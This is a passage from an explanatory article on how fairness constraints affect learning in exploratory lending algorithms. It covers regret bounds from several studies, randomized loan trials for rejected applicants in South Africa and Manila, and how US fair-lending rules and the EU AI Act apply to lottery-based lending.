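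A lender that keeps the original method could instead cancel the slowdown by exploring more often in the affected group. Raising *ε* for that group from 10% to about 13.5% would be enough here, and the lender would still make fewer exploratory loans to people who default than it did before the constraint (54 rather than 60). Yang and colleagues apply fairness constraints only to exploitation and leave fairness rules for exploration to future work.

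### Fairness in every round

Bechavod and colleagues require a lender to be fair in every round, including those in which it explores. The gap between groups' false positive rates (the share of would-be defaulters the lender approves) must stay within a tolerance in the true population, not only in the lender's data. With high probability, this must hold in all rounds at once. The lender has no outcome data in the first round, so it can't tell which lending rules meet the condition.

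Two rules are certain to be fair by this measure. Approving everyone gives both groups a false positive rate of 100%, and rejecting everyone gives both a rate of zero. Only the first produces repayment data, so the algorithm begins by approving everybody. It then:

1. measures the gap between groups for each candidate rule on the data from this opening phase;
2. keeps the rules, and random mixtures of two rules, whose measured gap is within the tolerance plus an allowance for sampling error;
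3. uses a contextual bandit algorithm to choose among them for all later applicants.

Mixtures of two rules are enough because there is only one fairness condition to meet.

A *contextual bandit* algorithm chooses an action after seeing some features, and then learns the loss from that action. Bechavod and colleagues count wrong decisions as losses, so a lender that rejects someone doesn't learn its loss. They show that the lender can convert its feedback into a form the algorithm accepts, but this doubles the bound on regret. One way is to record a loss of one half for every rejection, zero for every repaid loan and one for every default. Approving someone instead of rejecting them then lowers the recorded loss by a half if they repay and raises it by a half if they default, while the true loss changes by one in each case. The best rule therefore stays the same, and the true regret is twice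 the recorded regret. A lender that measures its payoff in money doesn't need this conversion, since a rejection always pays zero.

The length of the opening phase determines how fair the lender can guarantee to be. A gap measured on *n* outcomes has a sampling error of roughly 1/√*n*. If *T* people apply in total and the lender approves the first *T*^(2*α*) of them, it can limit the extra unfairness to about *T*^(−*α*), and its regret is about *T*^(2*α*), for any *α* between 1/4 and 1/2. With a million applicants, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

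| *α* | Regret, in wrong decisions | Extra gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1,000 | 3.2 percentage points |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 1 percentage point |
| 1/2 | 1,000,000 | 0.1 percentage points |

In the last row the opening phase never ends, and the lender approves everyone.

No algorithm can do better in general. The proof of this lower bound uses two almost identical populations and two lending rules that are accurate in both. Only one of the rules is fair, and which one depends on the population. To keep the gap below *γ*, the lender must learn which population it is in, which takes about 1/*γ*² applicants. Until then it can't safely rely on either rule, so it must often approve or reject people regardless of their features, and it makes mistakes at a steady rate. Setting *γ* to *T*^(−*α*) gives a regret of about *T*^(2*α*), the same rate as the algorithm's.

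Bechavod and colleagues call the effect of the fairness constraint on regret mild. Bandit problems can force a regret of about √*T* even without a fairness constraint, so a tolerance of about *T*^(−1/4) doesn't change the rate at which regret grows, though a tighter one does. Comparing growth rates also leaves out constants, which are large here. With a hundred candidate rules, it takes about four billion applicants for the proof's bound on the difference between estimated and true regret to fall below one wrong decision per applicant, which is the largest the difference could be. The algorithm may work much sooner, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

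The fairness requirement could make the opening phase expensive. If half of all applicants would repay, approving everyone loses an average of 150 per loan at the payoffs used earlier, or 150,000 for a thousand applicants. But the lender also gets better data than ordinary lending would provide, because it sees repayment results for an unselected sample of applicants, including types it would normally reject.

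### Never favouring a worse applicant

*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) defines fairness between individual applicants rather than as equal rates across groups. A lender may give one applicant a higher chance of a loan than another only if the first applicant's true probability of repayment is higher. The probability that the lender follows this rule in every round must be high.

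The rule slows learning when the lender doesn't yet know each applicant's chance of repaying. A lender that did know would follow the rule anyway. Suppose the lender has one loan to give in each round and chooses among applicants from *k* groups, whose repayment rates it doesn't know. If the confidence intervals for two groups overlap, the lender can't be sure which group is more likely to repay, so it must give both the same chance of getting the loan.

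Overlaps can also form a chain. If the intervals for three groups are 60% to 72%, 70% to 82%, and 80% to 92%, the lender is confident that the third group repays more often than the first. But it can't favour the third over the second, or the second over the first, so all three must have the same chance. The lender can drop the worse groups only when the chain breaks.

Separating the intervals of *k* groups can take about *k*³ rounds. After *t* rounds of equal treatment, each group has about *t*/*k* outcomes, and its interval has a width of roughly √(*k*/*t*). If the groups' true repayment rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, neighbouring groups differ by about 1/*k*. The intervals therefore separate when √(*k*/*t*) < 1/*k*, or *t* > *k*³. Joseph and colleagues prove that any fair algorithm can face a problem where it loses a constant amount per round for about this long. A standard bandit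 algorithm without the fairness rule starts to do well after about *k* rounds. With ten groups, ignoring constants, that is 10 rounds compared with 1,000 under the fairness rule.

When applicants have individual features, how much a fairness constraint slows learning depends on how those features relate to repayment. If the chance of repaying is a weighted sum of the features, the fair lender needs more data, but the amount grows only polynomially with the number of features and groups. If people repay only when they have every item on an unknown list of yes-or-no attributes, the slowdown can be exponential in the number of attributes. With 20 attributes, a fair lender's regret can be on the order of 2²⁰, or about a million. For a fixed number of groups, the regret of a lender without the constraint grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

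A fair learner can be slower because it has to treat people equally until the data show who is better, while an ordinary learner can act on a guess and correct it after a mistake. Joseph and colleagues show that the fair learner's speed depends on how often a learner would have to answer "I don't know" if it could make only accurate predictions. When people are described by lists of attributes, it can have to give that answer for almost every new combination.

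Equal treatment is also a form of exploration. Each group still under consideration gets the same share of loans, so the lender gathers data on weak-looking groups that an ordinary algorithm would soon neglect. But the lender can't favor the groups that look best in order to profit early.

This kind of fairness conflicts with most of the exploration lotteries that Keswani and colleagues propose. In the invented lender's round, under the working version of explore fairness, a person from group B with a 40% predicted chance of repaying gets about a 12% chance of an exploratory loan, while a person from group A with a 60% prediction gets about 9%. If the predictions are right, the lottery favours the person less likely to repay. The ordinary weighted lottery also breaks the rule if the lender isn't sure its predictions rank people correctly, because applicants it can't yet rank must have equal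 chances.

### Loans that can only become more generous

Gupta and Kamble (2018), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, ask what happens when applicants compare their loans with those of similar people who applied at other times. They study two versions of this comparison, in a setting where the lender decides the size of a loan rather than just whether to approve it.

Under *fairness across time*, similar people must get similar loans no matter when they apply. A bank in a new market may not know whether younger or older people default more. If it lends a certain amount to its first 18-year-old applicant, it must lend the same amount to every later applicant with the same features, whatever it learns. Except in trivial cases, the total loss then grows in proportion to the number of applicants, because the bank can't correct its first decisions.

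*Fairness in hindsight* protects people only against comparison with earlier applicants. If *x* is the size of a loan and *d* the distance between two applicants' features, a loan at time *t* must satisfy

*xₜ* ≥ *xₛ* − *K* × *d*

for every earlier time *s*, where *K* sets how much difference in treatment the rule allows. For example, with *K* at $10 per score point, a $1,000 loan to someone with a score of 650 means that anyone who later applies with 640 must get at least $900. For people with identical features, loans can grow over time but never shrink.

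Such a lender can't stop lending to a score band after a few unlucky defaults, which prevents the lock-outs described earlier wherever it has already lent. But it also can't withdraw from a band where only 60% turn out to repay, so it has a reason to start with small loans. Gupta and Kamble's algorithm, Cautious Fair Exploration, gives every applicant the same small loan until the evidence clearly favours one model of repayment. It then raises the loans for people who are good risks under that model and keeps the small loan as a minimum for everyone else.

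The best size for the early loans depends on how much the lender learns from them. Let *ε* now be the early loan as a share of a full one, and suppose that the information from each loan shrinks in proportion to *ε*^*M*. If *M* is 1, halving the loan halves the information, and if *M* is 2, it leaves a quarter. The lender needs about 1/*ε*^*M* early loans to learn which model is right, and the permanent minimum costs it up to about *εT* over *T* applicants. These costs balance when *ε* is *T*^(−1/(*M*+1)), which gives a regret of about *T*^(*M*/(*M*+1)). If small loans are as informative as large ones, *M* is zero and the regret grows only with log *T*. For 10,000 applicants, ignoring constants and, in the last two rows, a logarithmic factor:

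| *M* | Early loan as a share of a full loan | Regret, in full loans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 9 |
| 1 | 1% | 100 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 460 |

The researchers prove that these growth rates are essentially the best possible. In one of their worst cases, an unconstrained lender could make a single full-sized loan, learn from its outcome which model is correct, and never lose more than the value of that loan. Fairness in hindsight rules this out, because the lender would have to keep making full-sized loans even if the first one showed that it shouldn't. The constraint slows learning here because the most informative experiment, a full-sized loan, could lead the lender to lose too much money.

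### Why these results can coexist with a speed-up

In Keswani and colleagues' study, the exploration budget depends on the default cap and the number of exploit approvals, not on any group's cutoff. If exploit fairness leads the lender to approve more people from group B, the lender can still make as many exploratory loans as before, or more if total approvals rise. Under bounded exploration, the same change narrows the range in which the lender explores group B. The same constraint therefore has different predicted effects in the two studies because their exploration rules differ.

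The studies also measure speed differently. In the example where people who would repay have an average score of 700 and people who would default have an average of 600, lowering the cutoff from the 80th percentile of defaulters' scores (642) to the 70th (626) immediately raises the true positive rate from 88% to 93%. Under the rule of Yang and colleagues, however, the lender's estimates improve more slowly at the lower cutoff. With the same lender and the same loans, the constraint would therefore appear as a gain in a study that tracked true positive rates and as a loss in one that tracked estimation error.

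Keswani and colleagues report results for only one version of bounded exploration, so their experiments can't show whether a fairness constraint slowed it down.

The other studies measure regret, and their constraints are harder to satisfy. Bechavod and colleagues and Joseph and colleagues require fairness that depends on who would actually repay, starting from the first round. To guarantee this, a lender must collect repayment outcomes before it acts on its beliefs about who will repay. Exploit fairness, as Keswani and colleagues tested it, limits only a gap in approval rates, so the lender can check it without waiting for repayment outcomes. A lender that instead had to guarantee equal true positive rates in every round would face the same delay as the lender in Bechavod and colleagues' model.

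The table gives the predicted direction for each set of conditions. "Slower" and "faster" are relative to the same lender without the constraint.

| Condition | Measure of learning | Predicted direction | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint lowers a group's cutoff, and the lower bound on exploration rises in response | Error in estimated scores | Slower for that group | Yang and colleagues, proof and tests |
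| Constraint raises a group's cutoff under the same method | Error in estimated scores | Faster for that group, which gets fewer ordinary loans | Yang and colleagues, proof and tests |
| Constraint lowers a group's cutoff, but the lower bound stays fixed and the lender uses all outcomes | Error in estimated scores | Slightly faster | Calculation above |
| Constraint adds approvals, with a separate exploration budget | True positive rate | Higher at once, with or without faster learning | Keswani and colleagues, experiments |
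| Lender meets the constraint by cutting approvals, and the exploration budget shrinks with them | Number of outcomes seen | Slower | Keswani and colleagues, budget formula |
| Lottery gives one group more of a fixed exploration budget | Rounds until the lender knows the group's types | Faster for that group, slower for others | Keswani and colleagues, convergence theorem |
| True false positive rates must be nearly equal in every round | Regret | Same growth rate with a tolerance of about *T*^(−1/4), slower with a tighter one | Bechavod and colleagues, proof |
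| Lender may never favour a worse applicant | Regret | Slower, with about *k*³ rounds instead of *k* | Joseph and colleagues, proof |
| Loans to similar people may never shrink | Regret | Slower, especially if small loans reveal little | Gupta and Kamble, proof |

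## Who bears the cost of exploratory loans, and does lending law allow them?

The payoffs used so far, 200 for a repaid loan and −500 for a default, include only the lender's gains and losses. A default also hurts the borrower, who may face debt collectors and find it harder to get credit later. An exploratory loan exposes a borrower to this risk even though the lender's own model would reject them.

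The lender gets something back for its losses on exploratory loans, because it can use what it learns on later applicants. The borrowers who default bear part of the cost of that knowledge, but only others benefit from it. In the earlier example of self-employed applicants, a lender makes thirty exploratory loans to find out whether 90% or 50% of the group would repay. If the rate is 90%, about three borrowers default and a thousand later applicants can get loans. If it is 50%, about 15 default and the lender stops, which spares later applicants loans that half of them could not have repaid.

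Rejected applicants who would have repaid also lose out if the lender never explores. Whether exploratory loans help or harm borrowers depends on how much a loan is worth to them. Suppose a default leaves a borrower 300 worse off, even after counting the money they keep. If a repaid loan is worth 100 to them, they gain on average only if their chance of repaying is above 300/400, or 75%. If it is worth 300, for example because it lets them keep a job, the threshold is 50%. A person with a 70% chance of repaying would lose 20 on average in the first case and gain 120 in the second.

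One might leave this judgement to the applicants, who presumably borrow only if they expect to benefit, though people can misjudge what a loan will cost them. In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2008) tested which view fits the facts by having a lender reconsider randomly chosen rejected applicants.

### A trial with rejected applicants in South Africa

The lender made small, expensive loans to low-income workers. The standard loan ran for four months at 11.75% interest a month on the original amount, equivalent to 200% a year. The median loan in the trial was $127, about 40% of the median borrower's monthly income. The lender normally rejected half of its new applicants, and its managers suspected that branch staff were too strict.

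The trial ran in eight branches in late 2004. Loan officers approved 1,405 new applicants in the usual way. They judged 787 of the other 1,492 to be marginal and 705 to be clearly unfit for a loan, for reasons such as very bad credit histories, heavy debts or suspected fraud. For each marginal applicant, a computer randomly chose whether to show the officer the message "approve" or to confirm the rejection. The chance of an "approve" message was 50% for those with better credit scores and 25% for those with worse ones.

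The message was not binding. Staff whose pay depended partly on loan performance made the final decision and gave loans to only 53% of the 325 applicants with an "approve" message. Applicants didn't know that chance played a part.

Six to twelve months later, a survey firm that knew nothing about the trial interviewed 626 of the 787 households. Karlan and Zinman compared everyone who drew an "approve" message with everyone who didn't, whether or not they got a loan, so the officers' choices could not bias the comparison. They also obtained credit records one and two years after the trial.

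| Outcome | Effect of an "approve" message |
|---|---|
| Applicant in work | 11 points more likely |
| Hunger in the household in the past 30 days | 5.8 points less likely |
| Household income above the poverty line | 7.4 points more likely |
| Stress | 8% higher |
| Has a credit score after one year | 7.6 points more likely |
| Has a credit score after two years | 6.7 points more likely |

Only about half of the first group got a loan, so the effects on actual borrowers were roughly twice as large. The results for poverty and stress could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07 and 0.11). The average effect across all the survey outcomes was small but positive, at 0.07 standard deviations. The main benefit seems to have been that people kept their jobs. Everyone in the trial had a job when they applied, and many borrowers in the survey used loans for transport, so a loan may have helped some of them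 keep getting to work after a setback.

The applicants who stayed rejected did not borrow the same amount elsewhere. Rejecting good borrowers therefore harms them in a way that the lender's accounts don't show.

### Did the lender make a profit, and what happened to those who defaulted?

Of the 172 marginal borrowers, 71.5% repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of the borrowers the lender approved in the usual way. Karlan and Zinman estimate a profit of about $32 per marginal loan after staff costs, though they call the exact amounts speculative. The lender's usual loans earned considerably more.

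The lender could profit even though more than a quarter of borrowers failed to repay in full, because it charged interest of 47% of the loan over four months. By the earlier rule, a lender that charges this much and recovers nothing after a default breaks even when 1/1.47, or 68%, of borrowers repay. With the same borrowers, a lender that charged 10% over the life of the loan would lose about 210 for every 1,000 it lent. In this trial, the borrowers who repaid covered the losses on those who didn't. A lender with ordinary interest rates would have to pay for the exploration itself or charge its other customers more.

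About 49 of the marginal borrowers did not repay in full. The lender reported defaulters to credit bureaus, had collectors phone them often, and could take them to court or have part of their wages withheld. The trial can't show how much this hurt them, because it measured only average effects on everyone who drew an "approve" message. For example, it found no effect on credit scores among people who had a score, and its margin of error rules out an average fall of more than about 11 points. But defaulters were only 15% of those with an "approve" message, so even if each had lost 70 points, the average would have fallen by about 11. A 70-point loss on this lender's scale could decide whether someone got a loan, since the lender rarely lent to anyone with a score below 600.

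A lender could reduce the harm by making exploratory loans smaller or by not reporting defaults on them to credit bureaus. But if it reported nothing about these loans, the borrowers who repaid would lose one of the clearest benefits in the trial, a credit score that other lenders can see.

### How far below the cutoff does the evidence reach?

The trial gives good evidence about people just below the lender's cutoff, but its 71.5% repayment rate doesn't apply to all 787 marginal applicants. The 172 loans went to those whom staff liked best. Staff turned down nearly half of the marginal applicants with an "approve" message, often for reasons that were probably not in the files, and those people might have repaid less often.

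It provides even less information about the 705 applicants whom the officers had ruled out, almost half of all those rejected. They had no chance of a loan, so the lender learned nothing about how they would have repaid or whether a loan would have helped them.

The online lender Monedo lent further below its cutoff when it approved applicants at random. About 1,300 of these borrowers fell at least three months behind on their payments, but researchers used the data to compare credit models and did not study how the loans affected the borrowers. If defaulting seriously harms borrowers, a minimum score for exploratory loans protects them as well as the lender.

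A later trial found less benefit from lending to people near the cutoff. In *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with a lender in Manila that used its credit-scoring system to approve some marginal small-business owners at random. The results did not support the usual argument that such loans raise profits, help businesses grow and let households spend more. Karlan and Zinman found some evidence of higher profits, but apparently because owners let unproductive workers go, and their businesses shrank. Households also worked less and put more into education.

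The two trials had similar designs but different results, so a lender can't assume that an extra loan helps the borrower. The South African borrowers were employees who needed money to get through a bad month, and the Manila borrowers were business owners. The effects may depend as much on what people use the money for as on how close they are to the cutoff.

### Should groups with thin histories get more exploratory loans?

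The case for exploring more among these groups is that the lender knows least about them, so it learns more from each outcome. These groups also often have few past loans because lenders used to exclude them, so a few unlucky early defaults are most likely to shut out their good borrowers. Lee and colleagues argue that someone in a minority group should not be penalised for a model's uncertainty, especially when that uncertainty comes from past exclusion.

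The case against explore fairness is that a group given more exploratory loans also gets more of the defaults. In the invented round used earlier, the version of explore fairness that works as intended raised group B's exploratory loans from 22 to 35. If 85% of the 13 additional borrowers would repay, about two would default, and the lender would learn that it had been rejecting good applicants. If only 30% would repay, as the model predicted, about nine would default. Other lenders would see those defaults in credit records, so a rule meant to help group B could make its members look riskier across the market.

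The lender can't know beforehand which case it is in, because the loans are meant to reveal that. But it can limit the harm by exploring in small steps and stopping if the first outcomes are bad. Explore fairness, as Keswani and colleagues define it, doesn't limit harm this way, because a type's early defaults don't change its group's share of the loans or how long the type stays in the lottery.

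A public subsidy, like the one Komiyama and Noda propose for hiring, could cover the lender's losses on these loans, but borrowers who default would still have that on their credit records.

### Does a loan lottery discriminate?

Exploration raises two separate legal questions. A lender using a lottery can approve one applicant and reject another with the same finances, and explore fairness makes a person's chances depend on their group.

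Lee and colleagues argue that learning by exploration can be harder to defend legally than an ordinary credit model. They see the most risk where decisions greatly affect people's lives, where treating similar individuals alike is crucial, and where a lender has limited time and makes only a few rounds of decisions. In the last case, the lender may never reach the better policy meant to justify its experiments. Lenders also risk their reputations, because people judge random procedures partly by how familiar those procedures are, and few applicants expect a loan decision to be random.

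One of their examples is a lender that refuses a loan to someone its own model expects to repay. A lender can avoid this by using its lottery only to add approvals. A rejected applicant is then no worse off than under the ordinary model, and the lender can give the ordinary reasons for the rejection. The framework by Keswani and colleagues instead rejects everyone in the explore region who doesn't win the lottery. In the invented round, with lottery weights equal to predictions and no group adjustment, a person in that region with a 90% predicted chance of repaying has about a 17% chance of getting a loan. If that person were rejected, the lender would have trouble finding a reason in the application.

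Using group membership is a harder problem. Lee and colleagues say that exploring where predictions are uncertain is "meaningfully different from affirmative action", because it doesn't favour anyone for belonging to a group. Two people with equally uncertain predictions have the same chance, whatever their race or sex. Under explore fairness, in contrast, changing only the group in a person's file would change their chances.

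### What US law says

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 and extended in 1976, forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants at any stage of a loan because of their age, sex, marital status, race, color, religion or national origin. It also protects people who receive public assistance or who have used their rights under consumer credit law. A lottery that gives every rejected applicant the same chance doesn't appear to break the Act, because it doesn't select people on any of these grounds, even though it treats similar people differently.

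The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes Regulation B, the rules that implement the Act. Since the 1970s, the rules had included an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that hurt a protected group without good justification, even if the lender meant no harm. Lawyers call this *disparate-impact liability*. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April, removed the test.

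The dispute is about how to read ECOA. The CFPB points out that the law's text forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits and has no language about effects, unlike the employment and housing laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed claims based on effects. Opponents cite ECOA's purpose and history, including a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. They also argue that the effects test matters more as lenders adopt complex AI models. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows claims based on effects.

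The new rules still forbid lenders from using a neutral criterion as a stand-in for a protected trait if they intend to favour or disfavour people because of that trait. A lender that adopts exploration by uncertainty to improve its predictions therefore seems to be safe, but one that adopts the same formula to give more loans to one race may not be.

The rules on credit scoring also restrict exploit fairness. Under the CFPB's commentary, a statistically sound scoring system may use age, within limits, but no other protected trait. A lender therefore can't use race or sex as an input, as the framework's classifiers do, or fit a separate model for each group, as one of its theorems requires.

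### Programs for people who would not otherwise get credit

ECOA has an exception for *special purpose credit programs*, which lenders set up for people they would otherwise turn down. Until 2026, a for-profit lender could limit such a program to people of a particular race or sex if it had a written plan and would probably have denied them credit or given them worse terms under its ordinary standards. Such programs were the most obvious legal route for group-based exploration.

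The CFPB's amended *§ 1002.8 Special purpose credit programs* now bars for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programs. They may still use other protected traits, such as age or religion, but only with evidence that each participant would be denied credit because of that trait. A lender that rejects people for their short credit histories could rarely show this, even if most of those people are young. NCLC, a consumer law organisation, says in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the change practically ends these programs at for-profit lenders.

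The ban on using race and sex does not apply to non-profit lenders' programs for their members or for economically disadvantaged people, or to programs that federal or state law expressly authorises. Explore fairness would still not fit easily into a non-profit's program, because once a lender has defined who is eligible, it may not discriminate among those people on a protected basis. A lottery open to both groups with different odds for each would break that rule, so the lender would have to run a separate program for one group.

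In June 2026 the CFPB also withdrew its December 2020 advice on how for-profit lenders could design such programs. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B); Special Purpose Credit Programs; Rescission* (2026) explains that the advice contradicted the new rules, for instance by giving race as an example of a trait participants could share. It also raises constitutional concerns about a government agency encouraging companies to create race-based programs. Cooley's *Federal Agencies Rescind Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs* reports that federal agencies later withdrew a joint statement on these programs.

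Lenders can still base a program on thin credit history. The commentary on the amended section gives the example of a lender that designs new products for people who fail its usual standards because they have little experience with credit. Such a lender may not need the exception, since credit history is not a protected trait.

The next table applies these rules to the designs discussed so far, assuming a for-profit lender. It is an interpretation of the regulation and isn't based on any court ruling.

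| Design | Under ECOA and Regulation B | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same chance for every rejected applicant | Appears lawful | No protected trait affects the odds |
| Exploration by uncertainty, without group data | Appears lawful, depending on the lender's purpose | A neutral rule meant to favour a group can count as discrimination |
| Loans for people with thin credit histories | Appears lawful | The commentary gives a similar example |
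| Lottery odds that depend on race or sex | Appears unlawful | The lender treats people differently because of a protected trait |
| Race or sex as an input to the credit model | Unlawful | The commentary allows no protected trait except age |
| Limit on the gap in approval rates during training, with no group variable in the finished model | Unclear | The model looks neutral, but the lender chose it for its effect on groups |

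The last design also has a practical obstacle. Regulation B restricts what lenders may ask about applicants' protected traits, and it lets them collect some of that information only to test their own compliance. A lender may not have the data it needs to measure the gap, or may not be allowed to use it in its model.

These rules treat accidental differences between groups more leniently than deliberate ones. If a lender never explores and shuts out a group because of bad luck in its early data, the group has no claim under the CFPB's reading of the Act, because the lender did not intend to discriminate. If the lender then makes extra exploratory loans to that group to correct the mistake, it risks breaking the law.

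### Other US laws, and the lawsuit against the new rules

A lender that meets the CFPB's new rules can still face claims about the effects of its decisions. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that such claims remain possible under state law and the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. It adds that no federal appeals court has definitively ruled them out under ECOA. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict rules. A national lender may therefore have to monitor its approval gaps in some states, while federal rules limit how it can close them.

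The rules may not last, because the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May 2026 to overturn them. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend them in the meantime, so the rules took effect on July 21. Written arguments are scheduled to run until January 12, 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal.

In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies that lead to unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The article also reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. The warning matters for exploration because rent payments are among the few records available for people with no credit history. A lender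 that uses them to choose exploratory borrowers should check whether they also separate applicants by race. It is unclear how bank supervisors would treat loans granted by lottery.

### European law

A lottery that ignores group membership may be harder to defend in Europe than in the United States. Lee and colleagues point out that European discrimination law depends heavily on context, including whether a comparable person was treated better without justification. A rejected applicant could point to someone with a similar file who won the lottery, but it is uncertain whether this would succeed, since the applicant would normally also have to connect the difference to a protected trait. Lee and colleagues say only that random decisions could break the law under some criteria, and they call for more legal analysis. Lottery odds that depend on race or sex would be riskier because the connection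 to the trait would be explicit.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and imposes duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. It doesn't set rules on who should get a loan. Developers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and they follow certain safeguards. That could help a lender measure whether its model treats groups differently, but it doesn't authorize the lender to give one group a better chance of a loan. The duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest, so the actual date depends on whether that change became law.
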